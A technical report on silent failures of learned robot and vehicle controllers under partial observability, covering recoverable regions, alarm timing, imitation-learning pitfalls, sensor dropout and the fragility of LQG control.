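# Silent failure of learned controllers under partial observability and long decision horizons

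## Learned controllers, safe regions and the meaning of silent failure

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions for a physical machine. It learns to do this from data or trial and error instead of following equations an engineer wrote. Learned controllers steer cars, fly drones, move robot arms and adjust industrial equipment. Some of their failures are hard to notice. If a car's camera image is misleading, the network still outputs a steering command on schedule and of an ordinary size, but that command may put the car in a position from which no later action can prevent a collision. The failure is silent if no alarm sounds while there is still time to act.

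### The control loop and how a policy learns

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes every control problem using the same few parts. The state is everything that determines what the system does next. For a car, this includes its position and speed, the grip of the road, where the other road users are and where they are heading. The action is whatever the controller can set, such as steering angle and brake pressure. The dynamics determine the next state from the present state and action. Control engineers tend to write the dynamics as a fixed function plus a disturbance, while reinforcement-learning researchers tend to write them as a probability distribution over next states. The choice makes little difference here.

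A policy is the rule that picks the action. A washing machine that runs through a fixed programme without measuring anything works in open loop. In closed-loop control, the policy receives a new measurement at every step and picks an action based on it. This lets the machine correct for disturbances, but the policy's own actions also determine which situations it meets next, so small mistakes can compound over a long task. Each measurement is an observation, which contains only what the sensors register of the state. The loop runs from state to observation to action to the next state, often ten or more times a second.

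Imitation learning is one of the two main ways to train a policy. An expert, such as a human driver or a person guiding a robot arm by remote control, does the task while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Training then adjusts the network until its outputs match the expert's actions. OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to the literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026).

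Reinforcement learning needs no expert. A designer defines a reward, a number for each step that is high when things go well, and an algorithm tries out actions and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones. The tutorial by Vernade and colleagues uses the Half-Cheetah as its main example, a simulated two-legged runner whose task is to get as far as it can within a time limit. Many projects first train a policy on demonstrations and then refine it with reinforcement learning. In its plain form, neither method trains the network to report that its input was too poor to act on.

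### Acting on less than the state

Partial observability means that the current observation does not determine the state. A driver passing a parked van cannot tell whether a child is standing behind it, because the view through the windscreen is the same either way.

The history is the full record of observations and actions so far, and it often resolves what the current observation leaves ambiguous. A hot ceramic hob can look just like a cold one, but a cook who remembers switching it off a minute ago knows not to touch it. Policies differ in how much of the history they use. In Or's general formulation, the action depends on the goal and all observations so far, whereas OpenVLA uses only the current image and the instruction.

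A belief condenses the history into a probability for each possible state. Suppose someone reaches a bus stop at the scheduled minute, thinks there is a 50% chance that the bus has already gone, and finds the stop empty. If the stop is empty 90% of the time after the bus has left and 30% of the time before it comes, the probability that it has gone rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A controller that tracks a belief repeats this calculation at every step. It carries the old probabilities forward through the dynamics, multiplies each by the chance of the new observation in that state, and rescales them to sum to one. An exact belief keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. Large networks seldom compute a belief explicitly, but adding one may help. RB-VLA, a robot policy cited by Or, had a success rate of 32.5% without its belief module and 77.5%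 with it.

The horizon, written H, is the number of decisions in a task. Reversing into a parking space might take twenty steering corrections. A two-hour motorway drive with ten corrections a second takes 72,000.

### The safe region and the recoverable region

The safe region is the set of states that satisfy every operating limit. For a car approaching an obstacle, the only limit could be that its distance to the obstacle is greater than zero. Staying inside this region for the moment is easy, but it doesn't show that the system can remain there, because some states inside the region lead out of it no matter what action follows.

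Removing those states leaves the recoverable region. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls this region the viability kernel, a term from control theory, and defines it as the largest set of states from which some action keeps the system inside that same set. The definition is deliberately circular, because each permissible action must lead to a state that offers another, indefinitely. From any state outside the kernel, the system fails within finite time whichever actions it takes.

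A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer round it. The brakes take half a second to respond to the signal, during which the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking at 8 m/s² then takes another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. The car therefore needs 35 m to stop, and it becomes unrecoverable if it gets any closer before signalling the brakes. If it signals them at 34 m and brakes at the full 8 m/s², it still hits the obstacle 2.5 seconds later, at 4 m/s. A check on the operating limits alone would detect no violation during those 2.5 seconds.

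Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulated nearly the same situation, with a braking limit of 10 m/s², no delay and a controller that was penalized for every use of the brake. One version planned only half a second ahead, in five steps of 0.1 s. It delayed braking because it predicted no collision within that half second, then braked as hard as it could when a collision was already unavoidable. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 20 m to stop but travels only 10 m in half a second, so the controller detected the collision too late to prevent it.

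A reinforcement learning policy showed the same pattern early in its training. After 50 training steps, it took the vehicle out of the recoverable region almost at once. The vehicle was still inside the safe region, and the violation came later. After 10,000 steps, the trajectory in the same experiment stayed inside the recoverable region. Yang and colleagues prove that the states from which a given policy keeps the system safe are always a subset of the states from which some policy could. For an unfinished or badly trained policy, this subset may be very small.

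Recoverability also depends on the available fallback controller. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which a particular fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to prove safe, can recover the machine. This set can be smaller than the viability kernel but never larger. It determines whether an alarm came in time, because a recovery path is useless if no available controller can follow it.

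The available fallback can change how many failures are recoverable. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on simulated tabletop tasks with robot arms. The complete state of the simulator and policy was saved every eight steps, and each run was restarted several times from each saved point. A point counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of finishing the task from there at one half or more. When the policy carried on as before, only 14 of the runs contained a recoverable point. The experiment then added a second option, a short script that froze the arm, in some cases lowered it and opened the gripper, then drew the arm back before the policy resumed. With this option also available, 34 of the same 66 runs contained a recoverable point. Recovery here means completing the task, not avoiding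 harm, so the figures do not carry over directly to a car or an aircraft.

In those 14 runs, the median last recoverable point was step 44 of 220. In the runs where the robot later dropped the object, this point came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so an observer who waited for a visible error would have waited too long.

### Two times

A failure is silent if no alarm sounds before the state leaves the recoverable region, because any later alarm comes too late for the fallback to work. The alarm would normally come from a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running policy.

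An alarm at 40 m leaves the braking car a quarter of a second to spare. If the alarm comes at 30 m, the failure counts as silent even if the alarm is loud and correct, because the car will hit the obstacle. A late alarm can still be useful, since the car will hit at about 9 m/s instead of 20. Engineers need to treat the half-second delay consistently. An engineer who counts it as part of the system puts the boundary at 35 m and wants the alarm before that line. One who considers only the physics of braking puts the boundary at 25 m and must require the alarm at least half a second before the car reaches it, which gives the same deadline.

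Navigation engineers have worked with a similar pair of times for decades. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines two terms used in civil aviation. The alert limit is the largest position error the system may reach without a warning, and the time to alert is the longest permissible delay between the start of the problem and the warning. An integrity failure occurs when the error exceeds its statistical bound for longer than the time to alert and no alarm is raised. Car makers use the fault tolerant time interval from the safety standard ISO 26262, which is the shortest time between a fault in the electronics and a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that current practice leaves the end of that interval to subjective judgement.

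Neither idea fully fits learned controllers. The aviation time limit is a prescribed number of seconds, but the time a car has left depends on its speed and the gap ahead. The automotive time limit starts from a fault, but a learned policy can take the car out of the recoverable region even when every component is working.

Robotics researchers have recently begun to measure the two moments directly. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks with a limit of 520 steps. They restarted the policy from saved states to find a point of no return, which is the earliest test point after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeds 10%. They call an alarm actionable only if it precedes that point. Earlier studies measured warning time backwards from the end of the run, so an alarm could look early even if it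 came long after the task was lost.

A run can leave and re-enter the set of states from which a given recovery script works, so the boundary is not always a single moment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 runs more closely and found that in 8 of them, their script's success fell and then rose again by more than chance would explain. A fixed script can fail from one arm position and work from a later one. A run that leaves the viability kernel, however, cannot return, because by definition no path leads back in from outside.

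Other kinds of failure need keeping apart from this one. When software crashes, a sensor disconnects or a controller returns an error code, the trouble announces itself and an ordinary watchdog can respond. A failed task may do no harm at all: all 262 failures in the whole RESCUE data set were robots that ran out of time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 work on monitoring, separates *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026)

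 erratic failures, in which the policy's actions become statistically inconsistent over time, from failures of task progress, in which the policy keeps up a steady course of action that does not solve the task. Either kind may be harmless or dangerous, depending on where the machine is when it happens. An alarmed failure, finally, is one in which the policy goes wrong but the warning leaves the fallback enough time.

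"Silent failure" has a different meaning in the standard vocabulary of dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.) uses it for a failure in which the system delivers no output at all. A computer that is fail-silent in this sense is well behaved, because it stops instead of producing erratic output. The taxonomy's nearest term to the meaning used in this report is "unsignaled failure", in which the system delivers incorrect service without warning.

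### Or's definition

Or's review defines silent failure for each action separately. Or places a gate between the learned model and the motors, similar to a safety filter, which replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. For each proposed action, the gate can authorise, modify or block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. A silent failure (F = 1) occurs when the gate authorises an action that is invalid in the real state of the world, or when the evidence is insufficient to commit to the action it authorises. Or, who argues for gates of this kind, founded and runs STATE16, a company in the field. The review contains no original experiments.

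One example in the review is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a 0.25 s delay, 1.6 m/s² braking and a 0.2 m margin. It needs 0.95 m to stop, but an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of reliably clear aisle. If the gate lets the robot proceed, F = 1 even if the hidden part of the aisle is empty. Under the two-times definition, that case is not a failure because the robot never left the recoverable region.

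So Or's indicator also counts the gambles that succeed. This helps anyone auditing a fleet, where a hundred lucky passes may precede an injury. But the indicator needs a threshold for sufficient evidence, and Or lists how to set one among the open problems. It also depends on the rules in the gate. If the only rule is that the car must not be touching anything, driving on at 35 m is valid, and F stays at 0 as recoverability disappears. F also stays at 0 when the gate blocks an action too late, because the gate did not authorise the action. Or measures lateness separately, as the share of invalid actions that the gate stops before the machine is committed to them. The two-times definition accounts for lateness itself, and it fits better when the question is whether anything could still have saved the machine.

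Four properties of a task make silent failure dangerous. The first is hidden state, because a policy can leave the recoverable region while its observations look the same as on a safe run. The second is a long horizon, which gives small errors thousands of chances to occur and to carry the machine into situations the training data did not cover. The third is a narrow safe region, where even a slight error during normal operation can cross the boundary. The fourth is the potential for serious harm, since even one failure may be unacceptable, which rules out learning the limits by exceeding them.

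## How hidden state misleads a policy and the algorithm that trains it

Hidden state harms a learned controller in two ways. Sometimes the observation omits information needed to choose the right action, so no policy acting on that observation alone can always be right. At other times a good policy is possible with the available observations, but training on them still produces a bad one. Memory is the usual remedy for both problems, but it works less reliably than one might expect.

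### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when two different states produce the same observation. Aliasing is harmless if one action suits both states. If they need different actions, a policy without memory must be wrong in at least one, because it responds to both in the same way. More training data cannot help, and choosing at random only spreads the errors over both states. Such a policy can at best compromise, like a driver who slows down past every parked van because a child might be behind any of them. A monitor that receives the same observation cannot distinguish the two states either.

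Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, describe a task for a simulated robot arm. A block starts on one of two sides of a table. The arm must push it to the centre, withdraw to a neutral position, and then push it back to the side it came from. Once the arm has withdrawn, the recent images no longer show where the block started. Policies that received only the last four or eight observations still learned to push the block neatly to one side or the other. If both sides are equally common, a policy with no information about the starting side can choose correctly only half the time on average, and its incorrect pushes look as competent as its correct ones.

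### What memory repairs

Two successive camera images show how fast things are moving, which a single image does not show. A recurrent network carries numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation. A transformer takes in a window of past observations and computes how much weight to give each one. The internal numbers of either network can act as an approximate belief, although ordinary training does not require them to be probabilities.

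The window length needed depends on how often the sensors are wrong. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) analyse a model in which each observation identifies the state, except with probability δ, when it may be arbitrary. They compare the exact belief with one computed from only the last L observations and actions. With S possible states, the average gap between the two beliefs, summed over all states, is at most 2√S × (8δ)^(L/2). For 100 states and a 1% error rate, this bound is 0.13 for a window of four steps and 0.01 for a window of six, on a scale where 2 means total disagreement. The bound is useful only when δ is below 1/8.

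Memory cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded. If nothing in the last minute gave any sign of the child behind the van, remembering that minute will not help, and the driver has to slow down or move to get a better view. Old observations also become less informative when the state changes at random. If each new state is independent of the last, past observations contain no information about the current state.

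### Imitators that repeat themselves

In imitation learning, history also gives a policy a shortcut, which is to repeat the previous action. Suppose a recording shows an expert driver waiting at a red light and setting off when it turns green. The driver's action is almost always the same as the one before it, so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. On the road, that policy never sets off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can work out the previous action from the observation history.

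Standard testing misses the problem. Developers usually test an imitator on held-out expert recordings, and several earlier projects found that adding history improved the score on this test but made the actual driving worse. Copying the previous action works well on the recordings because that action is always the expert's, but in use it is the policy's own.

Wen and colleagues tested imitators on six simulated robots, giving them joint positions from the last two steps but no velocities. To measure how much the imitators copied their past actions, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators on the Half-Cheetah never moved from rest. Two observations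 still gave a higher reward than one on five of the six robots, so memory had some benefit despite the copying. The team then penalized imitators during training for keeping information about the previous action that the next action does not share. This raised the Half-Cheetah's reward from 820 to 1,250, against 1,336 for the expert, but a similar attempt with camera images brought no significant improvement.

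A learned policy can keep repeating an action even when feedback indicates that it is wrong. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a game in which one of five levers is correct throughout each episode. The expert knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it. The imitator has to work it out from feedback after each pull, and that feedback is sometimes wrong. The imitator's first pull is random, and at some feedback error rates it then pulls the same lever for all 2,000 steps, so it is right in only one episode in five. Engineers call this latching, and earlier projects had reported it in steering, braking and acceleration.

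The imitator updates its belief incorrectly because it treats its own random pull as if the expert had made it. In the training recordings, the expert made every pull, so a pull of lever 1 was strong evidence that lever 1 was correct. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the signal 80% of the time, and the imitator pulls lever 1 and gets a negative signal. Counting the pull as the expert's gives lever 1 a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and each of the other four levers a weight of 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02. The probability of lever 1 rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%, despite the negative signal. The correct calculation does not count the imitator's pull as evidence and gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) = 6%.

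Training on the policy's own runs avoids this mistake. The DAgger algorithm lets the policy act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached, and adds the answers to the training data. In the lever game, this training matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Behaviour cloning, which imitates a fixed set of recordings, could switch from success to latching after a small change in either error rate. Swamy and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulated running robots with a hidden target speed, where five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse but caused no sharp decline with DAgger.

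Recent robot policies still show the problem. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to type the code 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode. The policy has to keep track of how many digits it has entered, so the researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for encoding that number. The network encoded it more accurately on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of them. Their method keeps only a few key past images, such as those taken at each button press, so that runs with different irrelevant details look alike to the policy.

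Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic about long histories. They trained nearly 200 policies, with windows of up to 80 observations in simulation and 92 on a real robot, and found that performance depended heavily on the amount of data and the network design. On the push-and-return task, policies with long windows did worse than those with short ones when trained on half the usual data, but better when trained on all of it. One transformer design failed badly on this task, while a different network handled the same windows well. When a long-window policy managed the pushing, it usually chose the correct side too, so its failures came mainly from poor pushing rather than forgetting. Both this team and Mark and colleagues trace the failures to too little data for the histories the policy will encounter, so they disagree less than they seem to.

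### Experts that know too much

A simulator can supply information that real sensors cannot. In privileged-expert distillation, engineers use reinforcement learning to train an expert that receives the simulator's full state, then train a second policy to imitate it from observations alone. The method has worked well for driving and legged robots, and it is usually faster than reinforcement learning from observations.

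The right action for an expert that knows the full state can be wrong for a policy that doesn't. Suppose an expert knows whether there is a child behind a van. It drives past at normal speed if there isn't and brakes at full force if there is. A policy trained to imitate this expert receives the same image in both cases. If its training minimises squared error, it learns the average of the expert's actions, so with a child behind one van in a hundred, it brakes at 1% of full force every time. The expert's data contains no examples of slowing down as a precaution, because the expert always knows whether a child is there.

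Song and colleagues examine milder cases, in which the observations reveal the state most of the time. If the dynamics are deterministic, each new observation tends to narrow the belief, and the dynamics add no new uncertainty. A distilled policy with an exact belief then loses reward roughly in proportion to δ, however long the task. Random dynamics keep adding uncertainty, and Song and colleagues construct an example in which any distilled policy's behaviour differs from the expert's in proportion to δ × H, up to a ceiling. A longer window doesn't reduce this difference. If δ is 0.1%, δ × H reaches 1 after a thousand decisions. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in the example because it optimizes actions given the observations instead of copying an expert who has more information.

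Their experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid are consistent with this analysis. Without random disturbances, distillation with DAgger earned more reward than reinforcement learning on all three and needed less computing time. When they added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning did better than distillation at the higher noise levels. Longer windows sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not distillation.

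For robots with a motor noise of 0.2, experts trained with more noise produced better distilled policies than experts trained at 0.2. The improvement was large on the humanoid and small on the dog. Observations often don't distinguish nearby states, so an expert that acts similarly in those states is easier to imitate from observations alone. The advantage disappeared in the deterministic version of the task.

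### When training misses a good policy

Distillation may fail because no policy acting on the observations can copy the expert. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) studies an exactly solvable problem where a good policy is available but the algorithm still moves away from it. A controller measures one quantity, v, and tries to hold it at zero while a hidden quantity, z, disturbs it. The rate of change of v is z + u, where u is the control action, and the cost at each moment is v² + u². The controller takes a measurement every 0.05 time units, and a disturbance from z typically lasts about one time unit.

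The ideal controller is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, which estimates z from past measurements and has an average cost of 0.1989. This classical design has weaknesses when its model is wrong. The learner can choose only memoryless policies of the form u = −kv, where the gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. The best gain, 1.649, gives a cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% above the ideal, so the lack of memory does little harm here.

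The learner is an actor-critic algorithm, a common form of reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a function that estimates future cost from the current observation. In the simplest version, the critic's training target is the cost of one step plus its own estimate for the next observation. The actor then adjusts the gain in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. In Gözel's problem, the average adjustment is zero only at a gain of 24.79. The cost there is 0.2964, which is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy and 49% higher than that of the ideal controller.

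The error starts in the critic. Its estimate is a quadratic function of v, which is the correct shape for this problem. Once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, z restores on average exactly the movement that the control removes. Successive measurements of v are therefore almost equal, as if the control were hardly working. The critic has no term for z, so its fit assigns this persistence to v and predicts that a large v will keep the cost high for a long time. The resulting cost curve is too steep. At the best gain, its curvature is 16.7, while the true value is 1.11.

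The fitted curvature is h(1 + k²)m² / (m² − βx²), where m is the average of v², x is the average product of successive measurements, h is the time step and β is a discount factor just below 1. The error is so large because successive measurements are nearly equal, which makes x close to m and the denominator close to zero. A curvature of 16.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.996 between successive measurements. If only the control and independent noise moved v, the correlation would be about 0.918 and the fitted curvature would be roughly 1.2.

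A curve this steep makes a stronger reaction to v look worthwhile, so the actor keeps raising the gain until the control-effort cost balances the exaggerated benefit. Nearly all of the controller's cost then comes from cancelling z. The mean square of v falls from about 0.06 at the best gain to about 0.0005, so someone who watched only v would think the control had improved. With a critic that receives both v and z, the gain stays at the optimum.

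The critic can correct the error by adding up observed costs over many steps before relying on its own estimate. A parameter called λ sets the length of this lookahead, from one step at λ = 0 to the whole future at λ = 1. The extra cost stays close to a third up to λ = 0.95, which practitioners widely consider cautious, and then drops to about 1% between 0.98 and 0.99. The drop occurs when the lookahead reaches about two to three times the duration of a typical push from z. The right value of λ therefore depends on the machine. At λ = 0.97, the calculated extra cost is 29.6% in the standard problem and 3.9% when z changes twice as fast.

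Gözel then tested these results with neural networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. One group of networks received only the current measurement, and another received the last 32, enough to estimate z. The two groups performed almost identically, with median costs of 0.3175 without memory and 0.3165 with it at λ = 0.9, and 0.2338 and 0.2265 at λ = 0.99. No run beat the best memoryless policy. The critics with 32 measurements evidently did not use them to separate the effect of z from that of v, but the experiments do not show why they failed to learn this. An earlier implementation, trained for a shorter time, benefited from memory at λ = 0.9, so the result may depend on details of the software.

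The exact results describe the average direction of learning, and Gözel does not prove that actual runs end at the calculated gain. Six runs that started at the best gain all moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps their gain had reached only 4.82. In some PPO runs at λ = 0.9, the gain first rose and then collapsed almost to zero, which the theory does not predict. The formula for the final gain also assumes that the hidden disturbance is Gaussian. The neural-network tests cover one small family of problems and one algorithm, with no recurrent networks. They show that a learning failure of this size can happen, but how common it is in real robots is unknown.

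### Sensors that drop out

Sensor faults can turn a fully observed task into a partially observed one. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) simulated such faults on four robots: Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each sensor could fail alone or together with its group, as sensors on a shared power line might. At each step, a working sensor had a 1% chance of failing and a working group had a 55% chance. Failed sensors and groups each had a 90% chance of recovering. With these settings, a sensor delivers readings about 61% of the time.

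The team used PPO to train a plain network without memory, three recurrent models (GRU, LRU and LinOSS) and three transformer variants. They trained each type for a million steps from eight random starting points and tested every resulting policy over 100 episodes. With all sensors working, the plain network often did best. With sensor dropout, every type earned less reward. The standard transformer had the highest median reward on all four robots, while the plain network lost the most on average. Most recurrent models also did poorly and had more very bad episodes. The paper presents the scores as distribution plots without a table, so the transformer's lead is hard to quantify. The team attributes this lead to the transformer's ability to refer directly to whichever past readings are available, while a recurrent network has to carry everything forward through the gaps, but no experiment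 isolates that explanation.

These failures are very short, although Vogt-Lowell and colleagues describe them as persistent. With a 90% chance of recovery per step, a group outage lasts 1.1 steps on average. If each group instead failed independently at every step, for the same share of the time, its outages would average about 1.6 steps. The policy also receives a flag for each missing reading, which identifies the failed sensors. The results therefore apply to brief, flagged dropouts and not to a sensor that stays wrong for minutes while appearing to work. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensing, notes that few studies model outages that are correlated over time.

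The same paper proves that dropout reduces the average total reward by at most A × B / (1 − γ) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ. Here A measures how strongly future reward depends on the action, and B how strongly the action depends on the observation. For each sensor i, pᵢ is the share of time it works and rᵢ is the average size of its reading. The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the experiments, so 1 / (1 − γ) was 100. Because the limit is proportional to B, it is lower for a policy that reacts weakly to its sensors.

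The length of the outages affects only how far a single run can exceed this average, not the average itself. To cover 95% of runs, the limit needs an extra margin of C × (√(2τ ln 40 / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3)τ ln 40), where C is the largest possible loss in one step and τ is the number of steps it takes for the starting condition of the robot and its sensors to stop mattering. The margin is capped at C / (1 − γ), the loss if every step were as bad as possible. With γ at 0.99, it reaches that cap once τ is about nine steps, so for longer outages the guarantee allows almost any loss. The proof also assumes that outages are unrelated to the robot's state, so it doesn't apply to a camera that low sun blinds on one particular bend. It covers only policies that act on the current observation alone, so it cannot account for the transformer's advantage.

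Other researchers prepare the policy for faults or let it adapt to them. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, hide sensor readings during training so the policy learns to work without them. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a fault that, unlike a hidden reading, is not signalled to the policy. The fault is a constant shift in a sensor's readings, such as a hard impact might cause in a joint. None of the policies could move until the experimenters let them learn during operation. Two versions trained with partly hidden readings then regained nearly all their original performance. After the complete loss of a sensor, recovery was only partial.

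### Unable to represent the right action, or unable to learn it

Gözel names the two kinds of shortfall. The policy-class gap is the difference between the ideal controller and the best policy that the available inputs and network allow. The learning gap is the difference between that best policy and the one that training produces. A policy that receives only recent images in the push-and-return task has a policy-class gap. No training method can close that gap, so the policy needs a longer memory or another sensor. The latching imitator in the lever game has a learning gap, because its history contains enough information to find the right lever but it still needs training on its own runs.

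In most real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible policy, so engineers have to infer whether a low score comes from missing information or from poor learning. One way is to train on the same observations with a different method. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, behaviour cloning from two observations earned a reward of 592 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries earned 2,170 on the same partially observed task, close to the expert's 2,428, so behaviour cloning's low score was mostly a failure of learning. On the humanoid, DAgger reached only 812 after 500,000 queries, while the expert earned 4,963. This could mean either that the joint positions contain too little information or that a better training method would have found a good policy.

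## Why feedback from incomplete measurements tolerates so little model error

Memory and better training can bring a policy close to the ideal controller for its observations, but that controller is ideal only for one model of the machine and may be fragile. When part of the state is hidden, an error of about 1% in the model can make the machine unstable. Control engineers have known this since 1978, and recent work extends the result to controllers learned from data.

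### Estimate first, then act

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the textbook case of acting on incomplete measurements. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the state, u the action, y the observation, w a random disturbance and v sensor noise. The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, B how the action changes it, and C what the sensors measure. The controller should minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q weights deviations of the state and R weights control effort.

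The optimal controller has two parts. The first is a Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate x̂ of the state:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L [y(t) − C x̂(t)]

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The last term corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The second part is a fixed linear rule, u = F x̂. Engineers can compute L from the noise levels and F from the cost weights separately, and the combination is still optimal.

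If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, no filter is needed and the rule becomes u = F x. This is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), and it tolerates large errors. *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000) summarises that, in continuous time, the loop stays stable if an actuator is at least half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. It also tolerates a phase shift of up to 60 degrees in each control channel. LQG control has no such guarantee. The filter's prediction includes the term B u, so if the real actuator is stronger than the model's, every action makes the estimate wrong, and the next action depends on that estimate.

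### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978, John Doyle showed with a two-variable example that the guaranteed margin can vanish altogether. The plant, which is the control engineer's word for the machine under control, is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w
y = x₁ + v

The actuator's true strength is m, and the controller's model has m = 1. The cost function is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal action is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

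With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8 and both gains are 10. The behaviour of the whole loop then depends on the roots of

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m)

The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The fourth coefficient is positive only if m is above 0.92, and the last only if m is below 1.01. The complete stability test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) raises the lower limit to 0.93. An actuator just over 1% stronger than its specification therefore makes the loop unstable, even though the controller is optimal for the specified plant. With both variables measured exactly, the same gain of 10 would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.2.

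The upper limit is 1 + 1/(d × f). Engineers raise f to hold the state more tightly and d to track the disturbance faster, but raising either gain narrows the tolerable range. Lowering the gains helps little because neither can fall below 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625 for any q and σ.

The resulting instability can be slow. At m = 1.02, a small deviation doubles about every 16 time units, whereas without control it would double in less than one. For a while, such a loop looks much like a stable one responding to disturbances.

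### How much data a fragile plant demands

A learner could try to avoid the problem by measuring m precisely. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data this takes in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. In their setting, an exploration policy operates an unknown linear plant and produces N independent recordings of actions and observations. An algorithm of any kind then turns the recordings into a controller. The excess cost is this controller's cost minus the optimal cost.

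When a model has one unknown parameter θ, the Hessian H measures how sensitive the controller's performance is to error in θ. A controller designed for a value that is wrong by δ has a loss about ½Hδ² higher than the optimal one. The Fisher information I measures how precisely one recording determines θ. With a large number N of recordings, the best estimate has a squared error of about 1/(NI). An engineer who fits the model by maximum likelihood and then designs the controller as if the model were exact should therefore expect an excess loss of about H/(2NI).

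Lee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. For every algorithm, some plant close to the true one gives an average excess cost of at least H/(4NI). With several unknown parameters, the ratio H/I becomes the trace of the Hessian times the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Errors then matter most in parameter directions to which the cost is sensitive and about which the data contain little information.

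One of their examples is a discrete-time plant related to Doyle's, with unknown actuator strength. The weight on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise both equal r. As r approaches zero, H grows as 2048/r^1.5, while the information in each recording levels off. Dividing r by 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about 1,000. The optimal cost approaches a constant, so it does not reflect this difficulty. A variant whose plant is stable without control has the same growth rate with a much smaller constant, so fragility does not require an unstable plant.

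Partial observation is only part of the cause in this example. In discrete time, even the full-state regulator lacks a uniform margin. Its sensitivity H grows as 9/√r, so the same hundredfold reduction in r raises H by a factor of 10.

In the second example, the sensor barely registers the motion that needs correcting, and a parameter ξ sets how far the plant is from becoming unobservable. As ξ shrinks, the data become more informative, but the sensitivity grows faster, so the lower bound rises as 1/ξ⁴. In a third example, both effects increase the data needed. As a sensor parameter s increases, H rises in proportion to s and the information falls as 1/s², so doubling s requires eight times the data. Adding strong random probing to the actions raises the information nearly 1,000-fold but doesn't change this scaling.

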